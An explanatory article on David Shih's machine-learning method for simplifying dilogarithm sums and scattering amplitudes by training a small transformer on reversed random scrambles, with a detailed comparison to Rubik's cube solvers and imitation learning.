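# David Shih's machine-learning method for simplifying particle physics equations, and its Rubik's cube analogy

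## What was announced, and the background needed to follow it

In March 2026 David Shih, a particle physicist at Rutgers University, posted a paper, *Learning to Unscramble*, on arXiv, the site where physicists share work before journals review it. The paper describes a small neural network that simplifies long mathematical expressions one step at a time. At each step the network picks an algebraic rule and a place to apply it, ordinary software does the rewriting, and the cycle repeats until the expression is short. The network learned from simple expressions that a program had complicated by applying rules at random, much as a Rubik's cube solver can learn from scrambled cubes. Shih tried the method on two kinds of expression from particle physics, sums of dilogarithms and scattering amplitudes, and reported near-perfect success on both.

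Rutgers University brought the work to a wider public on 6 April 2026 with *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*, an article about Shih and the AI agent that worked on the project. That same month, *Learning to Unscramble Feynman Loop Integrals with SAILIR* (Shih, 2026) extended the method to a harder kind of calculation. Shih is the sole author of both papers and calls them "my two recent papers" in a seminar abstract, *Learning to Unscramble with Agentic AI*. Some accounts instead credit Shih "and colleagues", or date the first paper to April.

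### Two AI systems

Two very different pieces of software had a part in this research, and news reports tend to run them together.

The network that simplifies expressions in Shih's method has about 165,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with billions in large language models. It takes an expression coded as numbers and outputs a probability for each rewriting step available at that point, so it cannot write text or code.

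Claude Code is an AI agent made by the company Anthropic. *Adventures with Agentic AI (in particle physics)*, a set of seminar slides by Shih (2026), describes such an agent as a large language model, a set of tools such as a text editor and a command line, and a "harness", the conventional software that manages the model's responses and tool use. Under Shih's supervision, Claude Code wrote the programs, trained the network and analysed the results. Claude Code does not choose the steps when the finished network simplifies an expression.

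A notice from the Rutgers physics department (Rutgers University, 2026) blurs the distinction between Shih's small network and Claude by describing his use of Claude Code to help simplify expressions. WRNJ Radio, a local New Jersey outlet, called the method "artificial intelligence-assisted", which could mean either system. The university's longer article distinguishes the two. The distinction matters because the paper's success rates measure the small network and the search procedures around it, and are not evidence of how well Claude can do algebra.

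### Why physicists want shorter expressions

To predict how often a particle collision will have a given outcome, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude. This is a complex number that depends on the momenta of the particles, and the square of its magnitude determines the probability of the outcome. In the textbook method, physicists draw a Feynman diagram for each way the process can happen, up to some level of precision. Each diagram translates into a formula, and the amplitude is the sum of the formulas.

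The sum is often far simpler than its parts suggest. For five gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, a diagram calculation can give more than 200 terms. For one arrangement of the gluons' spins, all of them collapse to

⟨12⟩³ / (⟨15⟩ ⟨23⟩ ⟨34⟩ ⟨45⟩)

where each spinor bracket ⟨ij⟩ is a number computed from the momenta of particles i and j. This is a case of the Parke-Taylor formula, a one-term expression from 1986 that covers a whole family of gluon amplitudes.

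Diagrams with closed loops require integrals whose results involve less familiar functions, such as dilogarithms. Dersy, Schwartz and Zhang (2022), in *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning*, give an example from Compton scattering, in which light scatters off an electron. Direct integration yields four dilogarithms, two with complex numbers in their arguments and two that are constants, along with several products of logarithms. The same quantity can be written with only two dilogarithms, one squared logarithm and a constant. They also mention a calculation in a related theory that shrank from 17 pages to a few lines.

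A shorter formula is easier to read and shows patterns that a longer one hides. According to Rutgers University, simplifying can also avoid the tiny rounding errors that occur when a computer subtracts or combines very large numbers. For example, a computer that keeps about 16 digits will add 1 to 10¹⁷, subtract 10¹⁷, and return 0 instead of 1, because 10¹⁷ + 1 has 18 digits and the last one is lost. A computer can get the wrong value for a long amplitude in the same way when its large terms nearly cancel.

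Simplifying also has a theoretical benefit, because physicists learn a good deal from an amplitude's singularities, the points where it becomes infinite or is otherwise ill-behaved. Dersy and colleagues note that single terms can have singularities that are absent from the full expression, so the long form can mislead physicists about the physics.

### The dilogarithm and its three identities

Much of the method is easiest to follow on dilogarithms, which need only one variable and three rules. The dilogarithm is the function

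Li2(x) = −∫₀ˣ ln(1 − t)/t dt

For x between −1 and 1, the dilogarithm equals the sum x + x²/4 + x³/9 + x⁴/16 + …, so a pocket calculator is enough to evaluate it.

An identity is an equation that always holds, which means that one side can replace the other without changing an expression's value. Shih's paper, like the earlier work of Dersy and colleagues, uses three:

- Reflection: Li2(x) = −Li2(1 − x) + π²/6 − ln(x) ln(1 − x)
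- Inversion: Li2(x) = −Li2(1/x) − π²/6 − ½ ln²(−x)
- Duplication: Li2(x) = −Li2(−x) + ½ Li2(x²)

Reflection is easy to check at x = 1/4. The series gives Li2(1/4) ≈ 0.2677 and Li2(3/4) ≈ 0.9785. Since π²/6 ≈ 1.6449 and ln(1/4) ln(3/4) ≈ 0.3988, the right-hand side is −0.9785 + 1.6449 − 0.3988 = 0.2676, which agrees with the left up to rounding in the last digit.

Both papers then throw away everything except the dilogarithms. What remains is a set of three bare moves:

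- Reflection: Li2(x) → −Li2(1 − x)
- Inversion: Li2(x) → −Li2(1/x)
- Duplication: Li2(x) → −Li2(−x) + ½ Li2(x²)

The arrow in the bare reflection means that the two sides are equal once the logarithms and constants are put back. Without those terms, the two sides differ, since 0.2677 is not −0.9785. Dersy and colleagues defend omitting them by arguing that logarithms and constants are not hard to simplify, and that a record of the moves is enough to restore the missing terms.

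Simplification would be easy with only reflection and inversion. Starting from x = 1/4, they can produce only six arguments: 1/4, 3/4, 4, 4/3, −3 and −1/3. A program could try all six for every term and look for matches. Duplication removes that limit because it squares the argument, giving 1/16, then 1/256 and so on without end. It also turns one term into two.

### Why the right move is hard to find

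Consider this sum, which equals zero in the shorthand:

2Li2(x) − 2Li2(1 + x) + Li2(1 − x²)

Three identities and three terms allow nine moves. None of them makes the sum shorter. Six leave it at three terms, and the three duplications raise it to four. Yet one of those duplications starts a quick solution:

1. Duplicate Li2(x). The sum grows to four terms: −2Li2(−x) + Li2(x²) − 2Li2(1 + x) + Li2(1 − x²).
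2. Reflect Li2(−x). It becomes 2Li2(1 + x) once its coefficient is included, which cancels the third term and leaves Li2(x²) + Li2(1 − x²).
3. Reflect Li2(x²). The two remaining terms cancel.

Dersy and colleagues compare such a move to a sacrifice in chess, which looks like a loss until a move or two later. This sum also has a less drastic solution, in which reflecting the second and third terms and then duplicating the first makes everything cancel. But the two reflections don't shorten the sum either, so a rule that every step must make it shorter fails here.

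Trying every sequence of moves soon takes too much computation. If a sum always had just two terms, it would offer six moves at each step, and a complete search ten steps deep would cover about 60 million sequences. Calculations of physical interest can involve about a thousand dilogarithms, and therefore thousands of possible first moves. Scattering amplitudes involve different identities but pose the same kind of difficulty. In a summary of earlier machine-learning work on amplitudes, IAIFI, the US National Science Foundation's institute for AI and fundamental physics, made the strong claim that "no known algorithm reliably finds the shortest form." According to IAIFI, experienced researchers can take days to turn the raw output of a loop calculation into a clean result.

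### Simplification as a sequence of decisions

Shih treats simplification as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that involves a sequence of choices. At each step the task is in some *state* and has a set of possible *actions*, each of which leads to a new state. Here the state is the current expression, and an action applies one identity to one part of it. The sum above is a state with nine actions. The process is deterministic because applying the same identity to the same term always gives the same result.

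"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on the earlier steps that produced the current expression.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Shih's model is a policy network, which assigns a probability to each possible action on the current expression. For the sum above, a good policy would assign a high probability to duplicating Li2(x), or to one of the reflections that begin the gentler route, even though none of these actions reduces the number of terms.

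One of the two main ways to train such a network is *supervised learning*, in which each training example comes with its right answer and training adjusts the network until its output matches. For simplification, an example would be an expression together with a good next move. The answers are hard to get, because nobody has several hundred thousand expertly simplified dilogarithm sums. Shih gets the answers from the scrambling, and calls the approach "self-supervised" because a program produces them along with the examples.

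*Reinforcement learning* trains a network without example answers. The network tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Dersy and colleagues tried this on dilogarithms in 2022, and their experience shows how much the outcome depends on the reward. They first considered penalizing long expressions, but this taught the network to avoid duplication almost entirely, since a badly placed duplication immediately makes the expression longer. A better rule gave one point whenever the sum had fewer dilogarithms than at any earlier step in the attempt, and nothing otherwise. An extra penalty discouraged repeating an action to no effect. Because this score depends on earlier steps, they had to add the previous action and some earlier term counts to the state to keep the process Markov.

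Even under the better rule, the duplication that starts the three-step solution above earns no points, and the network is rewarded only for the cancellation at the next step. In longer sequences, the network may make many moves before earning a reward, with little information about which ones helped. Shih cites this sparse reward as a main reason reinforcement learning could not beat a conventional algorithm, even on small sums that reduce to zero.

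### Transformers, and writing the answer in one go

Shih's model is a *transformer*, the network design behind today's large language models. A transformer represents each item in a list as a string of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each item's numbers using a weighted mixture of all the items' numbers, and it computes the weights from the items themselves. The items are pieces of words in a language model, but in Shih's model they are the terms of an expression, so the score for a move on one term can depend on the other terms it might cancel with.

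The earlier teams had their best results with a different kind of transformer, a *sequence-to-sequence model*, which was originally designed for machine translation. One half of the network reads a sequence, and the other half writes a new one, one element at a time. For dilogarithms, Dersy and colleagues first converted the expression into a condensed form, called the "symbol", in which every dilogarithm identity reduces to the product rule for logarithms. Converting back is the hard part, and they trained the transformer to do it as a translation task.

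A sequence-to-sequence model can produce a neat expression that isn't equal to the original, which Shih names as the main drawback. Putting numbers into both expressions and comparing the results can catch such errors but doesn't supply the right answer. A policy network can only choose among valid identities, so if the code that applies them is correct, the expression's value never changes. At worst, the network wastes steps or keeps returning to earlier expressions.

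### From probabilities to a full solution

A policy network ranks only single moves, so a separate procedure has to turn its rankings into a complete simplification. The simplest is a *greedy rollout*, which applies the top-ranked move, feeds the new expression back into the network, and repeats. This is quick, but it follows only one path. "Greedy" means that the rollout always takes the network's top-ranked move, even if that move is a duplication that makes the expression longer.

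*Beam search* follows several paths at once. Shih describes a version that keeps 20 expressions at a time. It tries the network's 20 top-ranked actions on each, producing up to 400 candidates, and keeps the 20 simplest by some measure for the next round. A poor choice on one path does less harm because the others continue. The measure of simplicity matters a great deal, though. Suppose a beam of only two expressions judged candidates by their number of terms. On the sum above, all three duplications would drop out in the first round, and the beam would have to pick two of the six remaining candidates even though they tied on term count.

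*Best-first search* keeps a list of all the expressions it has found but not yet expanded. At each step it takes the one with the best score, tries the available moves on it, and adds the results to the list. If a promising sequence of moves fails, the search can return to a much earlier expression that beam search would have discarded. However, the list may become very large. Neither kind of search strictly needs a trained network, because the score can simply be the number of terms.

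The "modified best-first search" that Dersy and colleagues used as a conventional benchmark is narrower than an ordinary best-first search. It tries every identity on every term and keeps only the shortest result. When there is a tie, it reflects the first term and moves on to the next, which prevents looping but does not let it return to a path it has abandoned.

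## The Rubik's cube analogy and how the training data are made

The idea behind Shih's training data had already worked on the Rubik's cube. A standard cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and only one is solved. A program that turns the faces of a scrambled cube at random will almost never reach the solved position, so a network could go through ordinary reinforcement learning without receiving any reward.

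### Cube solvers, from rewards to recorded turns

McAleer, Shmakov and colleagues (2018), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge*, got around this by starting from the solved cube. Their program, DeepCube, turned a solved cube at random and trained its network on the positions along the way, some of which were only a turn or two from the reward. The scrambles didn't provide the right turn for each position, so the program tried all 12 possible quarter turns, rated the results using the network's current estimates, and treated the best-rated turn as the right one. As training went on, the estimates became good near the solved cube first, then farther away. Training sometimes diverged until the team gave more weight to positions near the solved cube. DeepCube solved all 640 fully scrambled test cubes, with a median solution of 30 moves and a median time of ten minutes.

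A year after DeepCube, Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019) introduced its successor, DeepCubeA, in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*. They trained a network to estimate how many moves a position is from solved. The training target for a position is 1 plus the lowest estimate among the 12 positions one move away. If those estimates run from 6 to 9, the target is 7. Using this network to guide a search, DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes and found a shortest possible solution for 60.3% of them. Like DeepCube, it generated training positions with random turns but did not train on the turns themselves.

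Takano (2021), in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, trained a network to look at a scrambled cube and predict the last turn of the scramble. The program made that turn and recorded it as the correct answer, so training needs neither rewards nor estimates. To solve a cube, the program reverses the predicted turn, gives the network the new position, and repeats. Shih cites both DeepCubeA and Takano's solver as earlier uses of the same idea, but Takano's is much closer to Shih's method because it trains on the recorded turns and DeepCubeA does not.

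Takano's scrambles were up to 26 quarter turns long, because no position of the cube needs more than that to solve. The network trained on 2 billion scrambles, each supplying 26 positions, for a total of 52 billion. That is about five times as many positions as DeepCubeA's 10 billion, though each of Takano's took far less computation to produce. Takano presents the 2 billion scrambles as a saving over DeepCubeA's 10 billion examples, which is a little misleading because each DeepCubeA example is a single position.

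On DeepCubeA's 1,000 test cubes, Takano's solutions averaged 21.26 quarter turns, compared with 21.50 for DeepCubeA as first published, 21.35 for a later version, and 20.64 for the shortest possible solutions. Takano's solver found a shortest solution 69.6% of the time, using a beam search that kept 262,144 candidates at each step. It had to keep at least 128 to solve every cube, so the network's first choice was not always good enough.

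Learned solvers now almost always find a shortest solution to the standard cube. In *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025) found shortest solutions for 98.4% of the same test cubes and also solved 4×4×4 and 5×5×5 cubes. In *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks*, Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026) roughly matched that method with wide beam searches and beat it with narrow ones.

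### Why random scrambles teach short solutions

Learning to reverse scrambles gives efficient solutions even though the scrambles are random. Takano's explanation is that short scrambles are more likely than long ones. With 12 equally likely turns, any particular sequence of N turns has probability 1/12ᴺ.

For example, one clockwise quarter turn leaves the cube in the same position as three anticlockwise quarter turns of the same face. The single turn has probability 1/12 and the triple has probability 1/1,728. A network that sees this position in training will therefore find the single turn behind it 144 times as often, and will learn to undo that one. (Takano's program also leaves out some obviously wasteful sequences, which favours short routes even more.)

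This is only a tendency, because many routes can end at the same position and the network learns their combined frequency. Suppose that a position has one shortest route and 13 routes that are one turn longer, and that the longer routes all end with the same turn, which differs from the shortest route's last turn. Together the longer routes occur 13/12 times as often as the shortest, so the network would give the wrong turn a higher probability. Takano's search reduces this problem by ranking each candidate solution by the product of the probabilities of all its turns, rather than by the probability of its latest turn alone.

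### From a simple expression to training examples

Shih makes the training data for expressions in three steps:

1. **Build a simple expression.** For dilogarithms, the program writes a sum of up to three random terms and adds one or two pairs that cancel, such as 2Li2(x) − 2Li2(x).
2. **Scramble it.** The program picks a term and an identity at random, applies the identity, stores the new expression, and repeats. After each step it merges terms that have the same argument and drops any that cancel.
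3. **Reverse the record.** Read backwards, the stored expressions lead from complicated to simple. For each step back, the program tries every possible action on the current expression and notes which one produces the next expression in the reversed record.

The result is an oracle trajectory. Each step gives one training example, which pairs an expression with the action to take on it.

A cube solver can skip the search in the third step, because an anticlockwise turn always undoes a clockwise turn of the same face. Reflection and inversion are just as easy to undo, since each undoes itself. None of the three moves joins two terms into one, but a duplication can be undone by duplicating one of the resulting terms. Once Li2(x) has become −Li2(−x) + ½Li2(x²), duplicating −Li2(−x) gives Li2(x) − ½Li2(x²). The two Li2(x²) terms then cancel, leaving Li2(x). The program needs no special rule for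 this, because it finds the right move by trying every action, which takes only three trials per term for a dilogarithm sum.

### A worked scramble

Take the cancelling pair 2Li2(x) − 2Li2(x), which equals zero, and scramble it twice:

1. Duplicate the first term. The sum becomes −2Li2(−x) + Li2(x²) − 2Li2(x).
2. Reflect the middle term. The sum becomes −2Li2(−x) − Li2(1 − x²) − 2Li2(x).

Walking back starts from the final sum, which has three terms and so allows nine actions. Only one of them, reflecting −Li2(1 − x²), restores the sum from the previous step. That sum also allows nine actions, and two of them give zero. Duplicating −2Li2(−x) produces 2Li2(x) − Li2(x²), and duplicating −2Li2(x) produces 2Li2(−x) − Li2(x²). In each case, the result cancels the other two terms.

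The scramble therefore yields two training examples:

| Expression | Action to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2Li2(−x) − Li2(1 − x²) − 2Li2(x) | Reflect −Li2(1 − x²) | −2Li2(−x) + Li2(x²) − 2Li2(x) |
| −2Li2(−x) + Li2(x²) − 2Li2(x) | Duplicate −2Li2(−x) or −2Li2(x) | 0 |

Shih writes that ties like the one in the bottom row do not arise for dilogarithms, and trains the dilogarithm network with a single right answer for each expression. This example is an exception, and training would count one of its two equally good moves as a mistake. The harm is probably slight, since both duplications complete the simplification. Ties are far more common in scattering amplitudes, where Shih changed the training to allow for them.

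The top row leaves out some good moves too. Duplicating −2Li2(−x) first cancels −2Li2(x) and leaves −Li2(x²) − Li2(1 − x²), which a single reflection turns into zero. This solution also takes two steps, but the program does not record it. The search looks only for actions that restore the previous expression in the scramble, and this duplication produces an expression that was not in the scramble.

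A record can also contain a long detour. If the scrambler starts from Li2(x) and alternates reflection and inversion for five moves, the argument goes from x to 1 − x, 1/(1 − x), x/(x − 1), (x − 1)/x and finally 1/x, so the result is −Li2(1/x). One inversion would return it to Li2(x), but the oracle trajectory takes five steps. Shih's scrambler cannot immediately repeat an identity on the same argument, which prevents the most trivial detours but not this one.

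So the word "oracle" is too strong, because the recorded route is valid but may be far from the best. Takano's reasoning about probabilities may explain why the training can still work. Any particular five-move detour comes up much less often than the single move that reaches the same place, so over many scrambles the direct answer should appear most often. The effect should be even stronger for long expressions, because the scrambler has more actions to choose from at each step, which makes any one long sequence rarer still.

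Shih's 100,000 dilogarithm scrambles gave about 478,000 training examples, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 52 billion Takano used for the Rubik's cube.

### How far the analogy goes

Cubes and expressions are both easy to scramble and hard to restore, and a good move on either may not look like progress. McAleer and colleagues found that DeepCube's 14 most common three-move patterns all consisted of a turn, a different turn, and then the reverse of the first. Partway through such a pattern, the cube may look no closer to being solved, just as a useful duplication makes a sum longer.

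Reversibility also matters. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes general software for problems of this kind. When moves are reversible, walking backwards at random from a goal has worked well in practice. Many robotics tasks and chemical reactions are not easily reversed, so for those the software can instead walk forwards at random from a starting state and treat the end state as the goal. A forward walk would be little use for simplification, where the goal has to be something simple. Algebra allows the backward walk because an identity works in both directions.

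A Rubik's cube has one solved state, while an expression can have many equally simple forms. Reflection and inversion can give each dilogarithm any of six arguments, so a sum of three unrelated dilogarithms typically has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions, all three terms long and equally acceptable. A solved cube is easy to recognize, but it is not clear from any of these versions whether a two-term one exists. In Shih's dilogarithm tests, the program counts a sum as solved when it has no more terms than it had before scrambling, but a physicist with a new expression does not have that number to aim for.

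Another difference is that an expression can change size. A cube always has 54 stickers and 12 possible quarter turns, so Takano's network can take in a fixed list of 324 numbers. An expression can gain terms, and each new dilogarithm adds three possible actions. The dilogarithms' arguments can also grow, because duplication squares them. Shih's dilogarithm network accepts at most 15 terms.

Finally, a standard Rubik's cube is never more than 26 quarter turns from solved, or 20 moves if a half turn counts as one. Mrzyglocki, Rokicki and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Large Rubik's Cubes within a Factor of 2.37 + o(1) of Optimal*, derived an explicit upper bound that covers very large cubes. No such limit can hold for all dilogarithm sums, because a sum can have any number of terms and a single action can remove at most three.

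Takano argued that the maximum, or at least an upper bound on it, should be known, because a network trained only on shorter scrambles would do badly on positions further out. If this were strictly true, it would be a problem for simplification, where the length of the scrambles has to be limited. Later results are more encouraging. Morozov and colleagues trained a 4×4×4 solver on sequences of 30 moves, yet it solved every test cube, with solutions that averaged more than 50 moves. Shih's dilogarithm network trained on sums with at most seven scrambling moves and did just as well on sums with ten scrambling moves.

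### When one mistake leads to another

Shih's method is close to *behavior cloning*, the simplest form of *imitation learning*, in which a network learns by copying recorded decisions. Those decisions usually come from a human expert, but Shih gets them by reversing scrambles.

Behavior cloning has a well-known weakness called *compounding errors*. The network trains only on expressions from the records, but when it works alone, each expression it is given depends on its own earlier choices. One bad choice can lead to an expression unlike any in the training data, which makes another bad choice more likely.

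Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how badly mistakes can compound. Suppose a network makes T decisions in a row, and makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert would meet. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, it would make about Tε of them. In the worst case it makes closer to T²ε, because a mistake at any of the T steps can lead to more mistakes for the rest of the run. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, that is about 4 mistakes instead of 0.2.

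Their remedy, DAgger, is to let the network act, ask the expert for the right decision in every situation the network reached, add those answers to the training data, and train again. Shih has no such expert, and the record of a scramble gives the way back only from the expressions that scramble passed through.

Shih relies instead on having training examples at every depth. A seven-move scramble supplies expressions one to seven recorded steps from the simple form. This helps because the network and the scrambler use the same identities. If the network picks the wrong action on a sum that is three scrambling moves from simple, the result is a sum that four scrambling moves could have produced, and the training data contain many sums of that depth. An expert's demonstrations would be less useful here, because an expert would seldom make such mistakes and so would seldom show how to recover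 from them.

The protection is incomplete because several mistakes in a row can take the network beyond the greatest scramble depth it was trained on, and even at lower depths the scrambles sample only a tiny fraction of the possible expressions. Shih therefore adds safeguards when the network is in use, such as preventing it from repeating an action on the same expression.

More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behavior cloning's losses need grow only in proportion to T, rather than T², if one network makes the decisions at every step and training penalizes it according to how little probability it gave the right answer. Shih's training meets both conditions. However, the result also assumes that the network can represent the expert's behavior and that the expert always makes the same decision in the same situation. Random scrambles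 can break the second assumption, because two of them can pass through the same expression and record different ways back. For inconsistent experts, Foster and colleagues find that the T² growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from. In algebra they often are, because another action can usually undo a bad one.

Some experimental evidence also supports imitation in problems like this. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), copying an expert worked better than reinforcement learning on tasks where the same action always has the same effect, as it does in algebra.

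### Whether real expressions resemble random scrambles

Training at every depth prepares the network for expressions like those in its data, but the expressions physicists meet in real calculations may be different.

Cube solvers hardly face this problem. Their standard test cubes are scrambled with 1,000 to 10,000 random turns, which makes them practically random picks from all possible positions. A hand-scrambled cube comes from the same finite set. Expressions have no equivalent of a thoroughly mixed cube, because there are infinitely many of them and more scrambling keeps producing larger ones.

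The form of a scrambled expression depends on choices in the program that made it. Shih used the earlier teams' methods for generating starting expressions, which for dilogarithms means building the arguments from short polynomials with small whole-number coefficients. An expression from Feynman diagrams gets its form from the physics, and the same pieces may recur throughout it in a way that random moves would rarely reproduce.

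For amplitudes, Shih added two scrambling moves. One multiplies a term by a fraction equal to 1, which introduces new spinor brackets, and the other adds and subtracts the same term. Shih says the resulting wider range of expressions will "better cover the test distribution." But the test expressions were also random scrambles, published by an earlier team, so the extra moves brought the training data closer to other artificial problems, though not necessarily to real ones.

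A scrambled expression also always has a simple form, because it was made from one, whereas an expression from a real calculation may not have one, or may need an identity that the program lacks to reach it. Amplitudes without closed loops are a favourable case, because physicists have proved that they have compact forms.

Shih did not test the dilogarithm network on sums from actual Feynman integrals. The only expressions in the paper that come from a physics calculation are five-gluon amplitudes of 8 to 228 terms, many of them too long for a network that accepts at most 25. To simplify them, Shih had to divide the terms into groups and add a beam search.

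## How the network chooses the next step

One intermediate step in the worked scramble was the sum −2Li2(−x) + Li2(x²) − 2Li2(x), which is one move from zero. It has three terms and therefore nine possible actions. Shih's dilogarithm network assigns a probability to each action, and it does well if most of the probability goes to the two duplications that each reduce the sum to zero.

### Coding the terms

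The dilogarithm network has 15 slots for terms. For this sum, the program fills three of them with numbers that describe each term's coefficient and argument, and pads the other 12.

The term −2⟨12⟩²[34], from an amplitude for a process with four particles, shows the coding in more detail. The first two numbers give the coefficient's size, on a logarithmic scale, and its sign. Each distinct bracket then takes up ten numbers: one for its type (angle or square), one for its power, and two groups of four that mark the particles. For ⟨12⟩ the groups are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Marking the particles this way avoids implying that particle 4 is greater than particle 1. There is room for eight brackets, and a final number records that the slot holds a real term, so each term takes 2 + 8 × 10 + 1 = 83 numbers.

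The network's input has a fixed layout, with room for eight brackets per term. Four particles allow 12 different brackets, six of each type, so a term can exceed that limit, and the program cuts off the surplus. The network then can't distinguish two terms that differ only in the part cut off. The four-particle network also has only ten slots for rewriting terms one at a time.

Short expressions rarely exceed these limits, but longer ones do. Fei and Liu (2026), in *Fast, training-free simplification of spinor-helicity amplitudes*, reran Shih's released networks to compare them with their own search method, which needs no training. They generated larger four-particle expressions by random scrambling and capped the number of brackets in the numerator. With a cap of 60 brackets, 87% of the expressions fitted within both limits, but only 33% did with a cap of 150.

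### Comparing the terms

The network first converts each term's code into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through three transformer layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between terms, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each term separately and has a middle layer 128 numbers wide. By a standard count, the three transformer layers hold about 100,000 of the network's 165,000 parameters.

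The attention step has four "heads" that work side by side, each with its own trained weights. In the usual design, each head handles 16 of the 64 numbers. From the current numbers for each term i, it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them lists of 16 numbers. The weight that term j receives when the head updates term i is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √16) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √16)

and the result for term i is the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.

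Suppose that when a head updates −2Li2(−x), the scaled product qᵢ·kⱼ/√16 is 2 for the term −2Li2(x) and 0 for the other two terms, including −2Li2(−x) itself. The weights are then about 0.79 for −2Li2(x) and 0.11 for each of the others. (These numbers are invented, and a trained head's weights may follow no pattern a person would recognize.) Most of the update to −2Li2(−x) therefore comes from −2Li2(x), the term that applying the duplication identity to −2Li2(−x) would help to cancel.

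The formula doesn't depend on a term's position in the list. Language models need to add that information, usually through a *positional encoding*, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. Reordering the terms in a sum doesn't change its value, so Shih leaves positional encoding out. Swapping two terms in the list then swaps their outputs and changes nothing else, a property called *permutation equivariance*. A network with positional encoding would have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant, and 15 terms can appear in about 1.3 trillion orders.

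### Scoring the moves

Each dilogarithm action applies to one term, so the last stage can score each term separately. A small network takes a term's 64 numbers and produces three scores, one each for reflection, inversion and duplication. The program uses the same network for every slot, so what it learns about a term in slot 2 also applies in slot 14.

This gives 15 × 3 = 45 scores, of which only nine belong to real terms in the example. The program sets the other 36 to minus infinity, which is called *masking*. It then converts the scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula

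π(a|s) = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

where s is the current expression, a is an action, and the sum runs over all actions b. A masked action contributes exp(−∞) = 0.

Suppose the two good duplications score 3 and everything else scores 0. With masking, each good duplication gets a probability of 0.426. Without masking, each would get 0.241, and 43% of the probability would go to actions on empty slots.

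### Moves that involve several terms

Amplitude actions are harder to assign to terms. Each action specifies a bracket such as ⟨12⟩, a version of an identity for rewriting it, and a place to apply that identity, either a single term or the whole expression. With four particles there are 12 brackets, 11 places (the whole expression or one of ten slots) and 11 versions of the identities, making 12 × 11 × 11 = 1,452 actions. With six particles there are 29,760.

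Rewriting ⟨12⟩ everywhere affects every term that contains it, so the score doesn't naturally belong to any single term's output. Shih adds an extra item to the input, called a CLS token, and computes all the scores from that token's output. The token starts as the same list of learned numbers for every expression. It takes part in attention like any term, so it collects information from all of them. In the later paper on loop integrals, Shih compares it to the summary token in the language model BERT.

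Masking removes far more actions here than it does for dilogarithms. A four-particle expression with three terms and five distinct brackets allows at most 5 × 4 × 11 = 220 of the 1,452 actions. Shih dropped the fixed list for loop integrals because it would be vastly longer, and most of the network's capacity would go into scores that the program then masks.

The figure of 165,000 parameters, which Shih also gives for the amplitude networks, probably leaves out the output layer, at least for six particles. An ordinary output layer that turned 64 numbers into 29,760 scores would need about 1.9 million weights by itself.

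The summary doesn't depend on the order of the terms, but an action such as "rewrite ⟨12⟩ in slot 1" does. If two terms swap slots, the summary and all the scores stay the same, but the action changes a different term. The network can therefore target a particular term only if the program sorts the terms by their contents, which then determine each term's slot. Actions on the whole expression avoid this problem. In a backup slide for his seminar, Shih describes the amplitude network as permutation-equivariant too, but that is true only of the dilogarithm network, where the scores move with the terms.

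### Training with several right answers

Training compares the probabilities with the recorded answers. Shih trained the dilogarithm network on 478,000 examples for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. He trained a separate amplitude network for each number of particles, also for 200 epochs. For each network, 500,000 scrambles of one to three moves produced between 921,000 and 950,000 examples.

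For dilogarithms, training uses the ordinary *cross-entropy loss*, L = −log π(a|s), where a is the recorded action. The loss is 0 if the network gives that action a probability of 100%, about 0.69 at 50%, and about 4.6 at 1%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss.

This works poorly as a description of the task when several actions are equally good, and in amplitudes they usually are. The Schouten identity, for example, can turn ⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ into ⟨13⟩⟨24⟩ − ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩. To go back, the program can solve the same identity for ⟨13⟩:

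⟨13⟩ = (⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ + ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩) / ⟨24⟩

Substituting this into the longer form gives ⟨12⟩⟨34⟩ + ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩ − ⟨14⟩⟨23⟩, and the last two products cancel. Solving for ⟨24⟩, ⟨14⟩ or ⟨23⟩ gives the same result. Each of these four brackets occurs in only one term, so rewriting it in that term has the same effect as rewriting it everywhere, which makes eight equivalent actions in total. Shih found an average of about 6.2 equivalent actions per step across the training data.

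The general form of the cross-entropy loss allows for this. If q(a) is the probability that the network ought to give action a, the loss is

L = −Σₐ q(a) log π(a|s)

With one right answer, q is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, which gives the ordinary loss. With k equally good answers a₁, …, aₖ, Shih sets q to 1/k for each of them, and the formula becomes the *multi-label soft loss*:

L = −Σᵢ (1/k) log π(aᵢ|s)

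The sum with two good duplications is a small enough case to work out by hand, although Shih used the soft loss only for amplitudes. Here is the loss for the network with equal scores above, and for another that strongly prefers one of the two moves:

| Probabilities of the two good moves | Ordinary loss, first move recorded | Ordinary loss, second move recorded | Soft loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.426 and 0.426 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
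| 0.85 and 0.02 | 0.16 | 3.91 | 2.04 |

With two good moves, the lowest possible soft loss is log 2, or about 0.69, which the network reaches by giving each move a probability of one half. With six good moves, the minimum is log 6, or about 1.79, so even a perfect network can have a loss that looks high.

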